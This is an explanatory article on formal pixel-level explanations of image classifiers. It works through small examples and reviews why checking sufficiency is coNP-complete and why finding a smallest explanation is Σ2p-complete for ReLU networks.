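# Formal explanations of image classifiers at the pixel level: why exact ones are hard to compute, and how SMT and MILP solvers compare with solver-free search

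## What a formal explanation of an image classification is

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, for example one of the ten digits or one of a few dozen traffic signs. Most current classifiers are neural networks with a large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why an image got its label. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reason. Its most widely used methods give each pixel an importance score and show the scores as a heat map. Researchers in a smaller branch, formal explainability, look for a set of pixels and a proof that these pixels determine the label, whatever values the others take. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) dates the beginnings of that branch to 2018 and 2019.

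A formal explanation of an image classification is a set of pixel values that lead to that classification whatever the other pixels are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the same form from outside vision. A journal's screening software rejects a paper. One possible explanation is that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point, and that these two facts lead to rejection regardless of everything else in it.

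### ReLU networks, logits and pixels

The hardness results and most of the tools concern ReLU networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. With only two classes, the network can output a single number, the difference between the two logits, whose sign gives the class.

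Training usually adds a softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax preserves their order, so proofs about the predicted class can leave it out. The rest of the network consists of additions, multiplications by constants, and ReLUs, each of which outputs either its input or zero.

The features of an image classifier are its input numbers. In a greyscale image each pixel is one feature, so an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, has 784 features. In a colour image each pixel has three numbers, and whoever computes an explanation must choose whether to treat them as one feature or three.

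### Sufficient explanations

Let v be the image, f(x) the class that the network predicts for an image x, D the set of images allowed as variations, and S a set of pixels. Then S is a sufficient explanation of f(v) if

for every x in D: if x_i = v_i for every pixel i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The pixels in S are the fixed pixels and all the others are free. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, list several names for such a set: abductive explanation, PI-explanation and sufficient reason. They reserve "abductive explanation" for sets with no unnecessary members and call the rest "weak". Not every author follows this convention.

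The set of all pixels is always sufficient because it leaves nothing free to vary. Adding a pixel to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because this only removes images that the guarantee has to cover. A set is not sufficient if the network predicts another class for even one allowed setting of the free pixels. Testing individual images cannot prove that a set is sufficient when pixel values are continuous, because the free pixels have infinitely many possible settings.

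### A network with three pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand has three pixels x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x2 − x3)
h2 = ReLU(x3 − x2)
s = 2·x1 − h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network predicts class A if the score s is above 0, and class B otherwise. At most one of the two hidden neurons is above 0 at a time, and their sum is the distance between x2 and x3. For the image (1, 1, 1), both neurons are 0 and the score is 1.5, so the network predicts class A.

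If x1 is fixed at 1 and the other two pixels can take any value, the score is 1.5 minus the distance between x2 and x3. That distance is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and the class stays A. Hence {x1} is a sufficient explanation. If x2 and x3 are fixed at 1 instead and x1 is free, setting x1 to 0 gives a score of −0.5 and class B, so {x2, x3} is not sufficient. Every other set without x1 is a subset of {x2, x3}, so it allows the same change to class B and is not sufficient either.

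A fixed pixel is held at exactly its original value. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe an explanation as the region of input space it covers. For {x1}, this region is the face of the unit cube where x1 equals 1. An image with x1 at 0.99 lies just off this face, so the sufficiency of {x1} does not guarantee its class. A separate calculation shows that the class is still A for every setting of x2 and x3.

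### Two domains, two guarantees

The literature uses two choices for D. The older one lets every free pixel take any value in its range, from black to white, while the other lets a free pixel change by at most a perturbation radius ε. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, worked out a general form of this restricted version for any of the usual distance measures. They wanted to use the fast tools that other researchers had built to search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the predicted class. Checking sufficiency within a radius is the same kind of search with some pixels held fixed. For images, the usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel, so each free pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others.

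The answers for the three-pixel network differ between the two domains. The table shows the lowest score that the free pixels can produce, starting from (1, 1, 1). A set is sufficient if its lowest score is above 0.

| Fixed pixels | Full range | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| x2 only, or x3 only | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| x2 and x3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| x1 only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
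| x1 and one other | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| all three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The set {x2, x3} is sufficient within a radius of 0.6 but not over the full range, so a guarantee within one radius may not hold for a larger radius or the full range. A set that is sufficient over the full range is also sufficient within any radius, because the neighbourhood is part of the full range. But a set that is as small as possible over the full range may be larger than necessary within a given radius. At 0.4, for example, the network predicts A with no pixels fixed, so fixing x1 is unnecessary.

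In an example from Izza and colleagues, restricting the explanation to a neighbourhood shrinks it from three features to one. Their classifier takes any three real numbers and returns 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At the point (1, 1, 1), an explanation that holds over the whole space must fix all three features, since x2 or x3 alone can grow until the inequality fails. If the changes to the features total at most 1, fixing x1 is enough.

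Both domains have critics. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common complaint that guarantees over the full range are so strict that the explanations become very large or uninformative. Such a guarantee has to cover every setting of the free pixels, and when several hundred pixels are free, most settings are visual noise that no camera would produce. One published response is to require only that the class stays the same with some minimum probability. Restricting the domain to a radius ε keeps the guarantee absolute, but someone has to choose ε.

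In *VeriX*, a system for computing such explanations, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) show that the explanation depends heavily on the choice of ε. As they lowered ε for one MNIST image of a zero from 100% of the pixel range to 10% and then 5%, more pixels became irrelevant. At 1% every pixel was irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. Wu and colleagues take an empty explanation as a sign that ε is too small to be useful, while Izza and colleagues accept it as the one correct explanation in that case. The number of pixels in an explanation means little unless ε is also reported. Wu and colleagues used 5% for MNIST but 0.5% for traffic signs.

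### Subset-minimal and smallest explanations

The whole image is always sufficient, so a sufficient explanation is not necessarily informative. Two standards of minimality exclude unnecessary pixels. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient. It is cardinality-minimal, or smallest, if no other sufficient explanation has fewer pixels.

Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but not every subset-minimal explanation is smallest. In the column for ε = 0.6, the set {x2, x3} is subset-minimal because it is sufficient and neither x2 nor x3 is sufficient alone. It is not smallest, because {x1} is also sufficient and has only one pixel.

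To test whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal, it is enough to free each of its pixels in turn and check that a counterexample appears every time, because adding pixels never destroys sufficiency. No such pixel-by-pixel test exists for the smallest explanation, since a smaller one may share no pixels with the set being tested, as {x1} shares none with {x2, x3}. Most methods for neural networks therefore aim for subset-minimality, usually with a deletion search that starts from the whole image and frees one pixel after another. The result depends on the order in which the search tries the pixels. With ε = 0.6, trying to free x1 first leads to {x2, x3}, and trying x2 first leads to {x1}.

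The vocabulary can mislead here. Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", and what they mean is subset-minimal.

It is unclear how much smaller explanations become in practice when the smallest one is required. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev wrote that the experiments available to them showed no significant reduction in size. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) found explanations much smaller than those from deletion search, on networks built as sums of small components. The earlier evidence comes from very small networks and the later evidence from a special architecture, so neither finding shows how much ordinary image classifiers would benefit.

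### Why a heat map is a different kind of object

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known heuristic methods, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around the input and take importance scores from that model. Gradient methods use the derivative of the network's output score with respect to each pixel. Refaeli and colleagues point out that these methods rely on local approximations, sampling or particular assumptions about how inputs vary, so their results have no provable guarantee.

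Two networks can have the same gradient heat map for an image but need different numbers of pixels to explain its class. In the three-pixel network, both hidden neurons receive an input of 0 at (1, 1, 1), where software by convention sets the derivative of a ReLU to 0. The gradient is therefore 2 for x1 and 0 for the other two pixels, so the heat map highlights only x1. This happens to match the sufficient explanation over the full range. If the constant 0.5 in the score is replaced by 1.2, the image still belongs to class A, with a score of 0.8, and the gradient is unchanged. But x1 is no longer sufficient, because keeping it at 1 while setting x2 to 1 and x3 to 0 gives a score of −0.2 and class B. In the altered network, changing any single pixel to its worst value changes the class, so only the set of all three pixels is sufficient.

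Anchors, a method by the inventors of LIME, comes closer to the formal notion. It divides the image into segments and selects a set of them as almost sufficient for the prediction. Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST digits and 100 traffic signs from the GTSRB collection by overlaying other images from the same collection and checking whether the predicted class changed. After 10 overlays per image, 85 of the MNIST explanations and 72 of the GTSRB ones still held. After 1,000, only 37 and 15 did. They did not test LIME because it is not designed to give robust explanations.

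The numbers show that "almost sufficient" can be far from sufficient. They don't allow a like-for-like comparison with the formal explanations in the same study, which are guaranteed only for changes of 5% or 0.5% per pixel, not for overlaying a whole new picture. The formal explanations also took longer to compute, averaging 175 seconds on MNIST, compared with 13 for Anchors and 9 for LIME.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also object that heuristic methods can give the same explanation for two inputs with opposite predictions. In their invented example, a bank approves one loan and declines another, and gives the same age range and income range as the reason both times. They cite tests in which such clashes occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. A sufficient explanation over the full range rules out these clashes because, by definition, every input with those feature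 values gets the same class. An explanation within a radius rules them out only for inputs inside that radius.

Formal explanations can also look odd to people who expect them to highlight an object. For a handwritten 2, Wu and colleagues found an explanation that included dark background pixels along the left and in the middle. Brightening those pixels could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3, so the classification depends partly on their being dark.

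### The complexity classes involved

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input, which here is the network and the image. The class P contains the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Running a network on one image takes polynomial time.

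NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether some setting of the free pixels changes the class. The certificate is the altered image, which we can check quickly by running the network on it and reading the label, though finding it may take very long. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. The sufficiency check, which asks whether every setting of the free pixels keeps the class, is in coNP because a single counterexample proves the answer is "no". Barceló and colleagues showed that this check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning it is as hard as any question in coNP.

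An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. It deals with coNP questions equally well, since one can ask for a counterexample and reverse the answer. The class Σ2p ("sigma two p") contains the questions that would be in NP if the algorithm checking the certificate could consult such an oracle. Put differently, these are questions with an "exists" wrapped around a "for all". The smallest explanation leads to one of them:

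Is there a set S of at most k pixels such that fixing their values keeps the class the same for all allowed settings of the other pixels?

The natural certificate for "yes" is the set S, but checking it requires answering a "for all" question that is itself coNP-complete. For the three-pixel network over the full range, the answer is yes for k = 1, with S = {x1}, and no for k = 0. Complexity theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that P is smaller than NP and NP is smaller than Σ2p. These complexity classifications describe the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may be easy, as the three-pixel network is.

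### What "exact" means

An exact explanation method is sound, complete and minimal. It is sound if every set of pixels it returns is sufficient. It is complete if every sufficiency check ends in a definite answer, so the method never keeps a pixel just because a check did not finish. It is minimal if the set it returns contains no unnecessary pixels, but a report of minimality should specify whether the set is subset-minimal or smallest.

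The first two properties come from the verifier, the program that carries out the checks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it as a function that returns proved, counterexample found, or undecided. A complete verifier never returns undecided. Wu and colleagues proved that a deletion search returns a sufficient explanation if the verifier is sound, and that this explanation is also subset-minimal if the verifier is both sound and complete. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, the search has to keep every pixel whose check was undecided, so the explanation is still guaranteed to be sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

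Completeness also assumes unlimited time. De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers routinely run with a time limit on large networks, and a complete verifier that reaches its limit returns "undecided".

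## Why checking one set of pixels is hard

Barceló and colleagues proved that the sufficiency check is coNP-complete for networks whose inputs are each 0 or 1. The proof below covers pixels with any value between 0 and 1. It shows first that the check is in coNP, and then that no problem in coNP is harder.

### A short certificate for "no"

The certificate for "no" is a counterexample x. The only difficulty is that x may not be short, because its pixel values can be any real numbers, including ones with endless decimals.

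If a counterexample exists, a short one does too, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On a counterexample x, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For all images with the same on-off pattern, every neuron's value is a weighted sum of the free pixels plus a constant. Linear inequalities in the free pixels can therefore express that the pattern holds, the pixels stay in their allowed range, and the other class wins. If such a system has rational coefficients and a solution, it has a rational solution whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Sälzer and Lange (2022) gave the full argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

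The on-off pattern can also serve as the certificate, since linear programming recovers a matching image from it in polynomial time. Bassan, Eliav and Gur used patterns this way in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) to extend complexity results for explanations from 0/1 inputs to continuous ones.

### Turning a formula into a network

To show that checking sufficiency is coNP-hard, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be as hard as anything in coNP into sufficiency checks. The usual choice is deciding whether a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsatisfiable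 is coNP-complete.

The translation gives each variable one pixel, with white (1) for true and black (0) for false. A literal l is x if the variable appears plainly and 1 − x if it appears negated. Each clause becomes one neuron:

ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3)

On a black-and-white image, this neuron outputs 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. If the network had only these neurons, grey pixels would make the translation incorrect. With every pixel at 0.5, each clause's three literals add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs 0, whatever the formula.

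Each variable therefore adds a term that penalises grey:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x when x is larger, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. Let P be the sum of all the variable terms and clause neurons. No term is negative, so P is zero only if every term is zero. That happens exactly when each pixel is black or white and the assignment they encode satisfies every clause.

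A network with one hidden layer can compute P. Pixels are never negative, so ReLU(x) equals x for each pixel x, and a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m hidden neurons. The network predicts class A if P is above 0 and class B otherwise. For the all-grey image, each variable term is 0.5, so P is at least n/2 and the network predicts class A.

The empty set is a sufficient explanation for the grey image if and only if P stays above 0 on every image, which happens exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast algorithm for checking sufficiency would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. A formula with 784 variables, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has about 10^236 assignments. The reduction also works for a non-empty set if we add some pixels with weight zero and fix those.

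The proof also covers the restricted domain. With ε = 0.5, the neighbourhood of the grey image contains every image. For a smaller radius, the first layer can stretch the neighbourhood to the full range. With ε = 0.05, for example, replacing each x by (x − 0.45)/0.1 maps the allowed interval, 0.45 to 0.55, onto 0 to 1. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves more generally that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on any set of inputs that contains an open set, meaning a set with at least a little room in every direction. A small ε may make particular checks easier, but the problem is still hard in the worst case.

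### A formula with two variables

Two variables are enough to see the translation at work if clauses may have two literals. Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2).

The only assignment that satisfies the formula is x1 false and x2 true. The three clause neurons are ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Adding a fourth clause, (x1 or not x2), with neuron ReLU(x2 − x1), rules out that assignment and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

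| Image (x1, x2) | Variable terms | First three clauses | P with three clauses | P with four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

With three clauses, the image (0, 1) is a counterexample, so the empty set is not sufficient for the grey image. Fixing either pixel at 0.5 is sufficient, because that pixel's variable term then stays at 0.5 and P cannot reach 0.

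With four clauses there is no counterexample. Algebra shows that P equals 1 plus the absolute difference between the two pixels' distances from 0.5, so P never falls below 1. The table's six rows cannot prove this because they cover only some of the possible pixel values. No known method quickly finds such an algebraic shortcut for every formula with hundreds of variables.

The hardness does not depend on the tie at P = 0. Suppose a formula is unsatisfiable and no clause repeats a variable. Rounding each pixel of any image to black or white gives an assignment that makes some clause false. In that clause, each literal's value equals the distance between its pixel and the rounded value. The clause neuron therefore outputs at least 1 minus the sum of these distances, and the variable terms add at least that sum. So P is at least 1 for every image, and moving the class boundary from 0 to 0.5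 would not change the answers.

### NP-complete or coNP-complete

Papers often state that verifying a neural network "is NP-complete". Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. The sufficiency check is coNP-complete because it requires deciding whether there is none. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the existence question "verification" and treat the "for all inputs" version separately, as coNP-complete.

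The distinction doesn't affect running time, but it does affect what evidence can support an answer. A quick search may find an altered image, and one is enough to prove that a set is insufficient. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some sufficient sets have no short proof of sufficiency in any proof system.

Within a radius ε, the sufficiency check is robustness verification (ruling out adversarial examples) with some pixels held fixed. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that complete verifiers and the yearly competition between verification tools use queries of this form, which specify a box of inputs and a region of wrong outputs. Results about verification, including the hardness results, therefore carry over to sufficiency checks.

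### The first proof and its repair

The first widely cited proof is in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the SMT solver of that name. The proof concerns whether some input satisfies a property made of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and it translates 3-SAT with the same kind of clause neuron as above. The loose wording comes partly from the paper's introduction, which describes verifying even simple properties as NP-complete.

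The proof had two flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, set out to mend. Katz and colleagues took an input as the certificate without showing that a short one exists. They also used a faulty device against grey inputs. For a small number ε, they computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and required the result to lie between 0 and ε, in the belief that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. At x = 0.5 both terms are zero, which is within the permitted range. The consequence is drastic: the all-grey input passes every test for every formula with three literals per clause, so the translation makes unsatisfiable formulas look satisfiable.

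The claim of NP-completeness was correct, but Sälzer and Lange replaced the device in the proof with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They report that Katz and colleagues repaired this part differently in an extended version of their article.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The network P above is a small variation on their construction, equal to n/2 minus the output of their network. They also showed that the hardness does not depend on peculiar weights. The problem stays NP-hard if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. It also stays hard if no neuron has more than two inputs with non-zero weight. Ordinary image classifiers are far less restricted than this, so no simple limit of this kind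 on architecture or weights excludes the hard cases.

### Worst case and trained networks

Because checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, no algorithm can answer every check in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. Checks on trained networks are not necessarily slow, however. The network P encodes a logic puzzle, and training on digits would not produce it. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation of their analysis, and they suggest looking for parameters that track difficulty in practice more closely.

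*Reluplex* showed that some real networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying both states of every ReLU would mean checking about 10^90 cases, but they proved several properties because the solver never had to split many of the ReLUs into separate cases. Those networks took only a few distances, angles and speeds as input, so the results are weak evidence about images with hundreds of free pixels.

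Exact verification can stay hard even after small random changes to a network's weights, so the difficulty does not depend on the weights lining up exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers an adversary who picks a network, after which every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary could pick. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048. In contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially built examples but fast on average after a small random change to them.

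The network P is not enough for this proof because its values in the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases differ by about 1 however long the formula is, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian instead started from formulas that either are satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. A network with four ReLUs per clause turns the difference into an output gap that grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, as fast as the effect of the noise. The noise then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

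The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks. Soltanalian also notes that the theorem does not rule out fast algorithms when the input dimension is fixed, few neurons are unstable, or training has produced wide margins.

### Few free pixels

A sufficiency check has one input dimension for each free pixel, because fixed pixels are constants. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches between on and off along a flat boundary. With d free pixels, these n boundaries divide the space of images into at most about n^d regions. The network is linear on each region, so the check can be done by solving one linear program per region. With h hidden layers of n neurons each, the bound becomes n^(hd).

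With 100 neurons in one hidden layer, two free pixels give about 10,000 regions, which is easy to handle, but ten give about 10^20. An algorithm would be much better if its running time were polynomial in the size of the network, with an exponent that doesn't depend on d, even if the time grew steeply with d. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to d even with one hidden layer, so listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

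The problem can be hard even with so few inputs because one real number can select among many options. In their proof, they start from a graph in which each node has one of k colours, and ask whether one can pick a node of each colour so that all the picked nodes are connected to each other. The network has k inputs, one for each colour, and each node is labelled with a number. The output rises in a narrow spike when an input equals the label of a node of its colour, and again when two inputs add up to the sum of the labels of two connected nodes. They choose the labels so that no two pairs have the same sum. The output can reach its full height of k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the desired nodes exist.

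Deep networks can be hard to check even with a single input and narrow layers. Bournez and colleagues encoded the truth values of all the variables in a 3-SAT formula as the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. Successive layers read off the digits and test the clauses. Four neurons per layer are enough to make the existence question NP-complete. With one neuron per layer, the question is solvable in polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open.

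These results for very few inputs depend on pixels having extremely fine gradations. Standard images store 256 levels per pixel, so a check with one free pixel takes at most 256 runs of the network, and a check with two takes at most 65,536. Ten free pixels have about 10^24 possible settings, which is too many to try one by one. Checking the 3-SAT network P, by contrast, is just as hard with 256 levels as with continuous values, because the difficulty comes from choosing black or white for each free pixel.

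### Few unstable ReLUs

In an image check, most pixels are usually free, which makes the bound based on regions extremely large. The number of ReLUs then gives a better bound. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because one can try every on-off pattern and solve a linear program for each. With 100 ReLUs and 784 free pixels, there are at most 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30, while the bound based on regions is 100^784.

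Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either positive or negative in the allowed region, add to this count. A stable ReLU always outputs zero or always passes its input on, so there is only one case to consider. For verifiers that split on ReLU states, the search grows as 2^U in the worst case, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). Making ten of them stable cuts the worst case by a factor of 1,024. In the network P, one neuron per variable and every clause neuron are unstable over the full range, so U is n + m.

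The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the set being checked as well as on the network. In the three-pixel network from the previous section, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x3 − x2). If x2 and x3 are both free over the full range, both neurons are unstable. If x3 is fixed at 1, then x2 − x3 is never positive and x3 − x2 is never negative, so both neurons are stable and the whole network is linear. Freeing a pixel or raising ε can only widen the range of a neuron's input, so it can turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones but never the reverse. The worst-case time for a check therefore rises as a search for a small explanation frees more pixels.

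## Why finding the smallest explanation is harder still

A sufficiency check starts from a given set of pixels, but finding an explanation also involves choosing the set. How much harder this is depends on the kind of explanation sought. Barceló and colleagues classified several such problems for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs.

### The smallest change

One of these problems is to decide whether changing at most k pixels can flip the class, which reverses the question that an explanation answers. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is in NP because the pixels and their new values are both "exists" choices, so the altered image is a certificate for both.

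Barceló and colleagues proved hardness using vertex covers. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k nodes is NP-complete. Their network has one pixel per node and outputs 1 if every edge has at least one white end, and 0 otherwise. If the graph has any edges, the all-black image gets a 0. The smallest number of pixels that must turn white to change that output to 1 is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

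### A subset-minimal explanation

A deletion search needs to try each pixel only once, because fixing fewer pixels cannot remove a counterexample. It therefore takes 784 checks to find a subset-minimal explanation of an MNIST image. With an NP oracle to answer the checks, the search takes polynomial time.

Finding a subset-minimal explanation is also at least as hard as checking whether a set of pixels is sufficient. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only subset-minimal explanation. A method that always finds a subset-minimal explanation therefore decides whether the empty set is sufficient, which is the coNP-hard question from the previous section.

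When a classifier's checks are fast, a subset-minimal explanation is also fast to find, but a smallest one can still be hard to find. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that give an input the majority label of its k closest training examples. With Euclidean distance and a fixed k, a check and a subset-minimal explanation each take polynomial time, but finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard.

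### The smallest explanation

An MNIST image has about 2 × 10^22 sets of ten pixels, and the definition of sufficiency provides no rule for choosing which to try. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a sufficient explanation with at most k pixels is Σ2p-complete.

They started from formulas that join terms with "or", where each term joins literals with "and". An implicant is a set of literals that, when all are true, makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take, so every term is an implicant. Shortest Implicant Core is the problem of deciding whether the last term contains an implicant with at most k literals, and Umans had already proved it Σ2p-complete.

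An implicant is much the same thing as a sufficient explanation. The obvious translation is a network that computes the formula, together with an image that makes the last term true. But the image also has to give values to the variables outside that term, and a small explanation might use those. Take the formula

(not c) or (a and b)

with k = 1 and the image a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. Neither a nor b makes the formula true alone, so the correct answer is no. Yet fixing c at 0 is a sufficient explanation with one pixel. Setting c to 1 in the image would avoid the problem here, but for some formulas no choice of values does.

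Barceló and colleagues therefore made k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copies of the outside variables, and joined them with "and". The example becomes

((not c1) or (a and b)) and ((not c2) or (a and b)).

Fixing c1 at 0 is no longer sufficient, because c2 can change to 1. In general, k fixed pixels cannot include an outside variable from each of the k + 1 copies, so at least one copy has no outside variables fixed. The fixed pixels from the last term must make that copy true on their own, so they contain an implicant.

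*Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, by Bassan and colleagues, extends the proof to continuous pixels, whether they can change without limit or only within a radius. As in the proof for a single check, extra terms in the network rule out grey images as counterexamples.

If polynomially many NP-oracle calls could find a smallest explanation, they could also solve every problem in Σ2p, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A deletion search makes only polynomially many calls, so choosing its traversal order cleverly is unlikely to guarantee a smallest explanation.

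### Decision diagrams, perceptrons and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of classifier, decision diagrams and perceptrons. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and ends in a class; decision trees are a special case. In the paper's diagrams, no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold.

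| Problem | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest explanation | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

It is easy to check whether a set of fixed features explains a decision diagram's output. The check removes the branches that contradict those features and tests whether every end node that is still reachable has the same class. But finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, even for decision trees. With a ReLU network, checking each set is hard too, which adds to the difficulty of choosing one.

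The problem in the last row is to count the settings of the free features that lead to class 1. #P is the class of such counting problems, and Barceló and colleagues describe it as widely believed to be harder than Σ2p. Dividing the count by the total number of settings gives the probability of class 1 when the free features are random. For perceptrons, computing the exact count is #P-complete, but an algorithm can approximate it closely in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, even a close approximation is impossible in polynomial time under standard assumptions.

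### Why a perceptron is easy

In a perceptron each feature adds its own amount to the score, independently of the others. Consider three pixels between 0 and 1 and the score

5·x1 + 3·x2 − 3·x3 − 1.5,

with class A if the score is above 0. The image (1, 1, 0) has a score of 6.5. Freeing x1 can lower the score by at most 5, by setting x1 to 0. Freeing x2 can lower it by 3, and so can freeing x3, by setting it to 1.

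A set is sufficient if the losses from all the free pixels add up to less than 6.5. Fixing the pixels with the largest losses first gives a smallest sufficient set. Barceló and colleagues prove this by an exchange argument, because swapping a fixed feature for one with a larger loss never lowers the worst score. Here, fixing x1 leaves a possible loss of 6, so {x1} is sufficient, and it is a smallest explanation because the empty set allows a loss of 11.

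A deletion search that tries to free x1 first ends at the larger set {x2, x3}. In a perceptron, however, freeing pixels in order of increasing loss always leads to a smallest explanation.

With hidden layers, the losses from freeing individual pixels can no longer simply be added. In the three-pixel network from the first section, with x1 fixed at 1, freeing x2 to vary over its full range lowers the worst score by 1, and freeing x3 as well lowers it no further. A pixel has no single loss to rank it by, because its effect depends on which other pixels are free.

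### How many subset-minimal explanations there are

One image can have an enormous number of subset-minimal explanations. The standard example is the majority function, which Bassan and colleagues use in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Suppose an image has n = 2k + 1 black-or-white pixels and its class is A if at least k + 1 are white. If the image is all white, fixing any k + 1 pixels guarantees A, but fixing only k does not, because the other k + 1 can all turn black. Every set of k + 1 pixels is therefore a subset-minimal explanation, and the number of these sets grows like 2^n/√n. With 783 pixels, one fewer than in an MNIST image, there are about 10^234.

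All of these explanations have the same size, so any of them is a smallest one. A perceptron can compute the majority function. Having many explanations does not make a smallest one hard to find, but it does make listing them all infeasible, and the one a user sees may be chosen arbitrarily.

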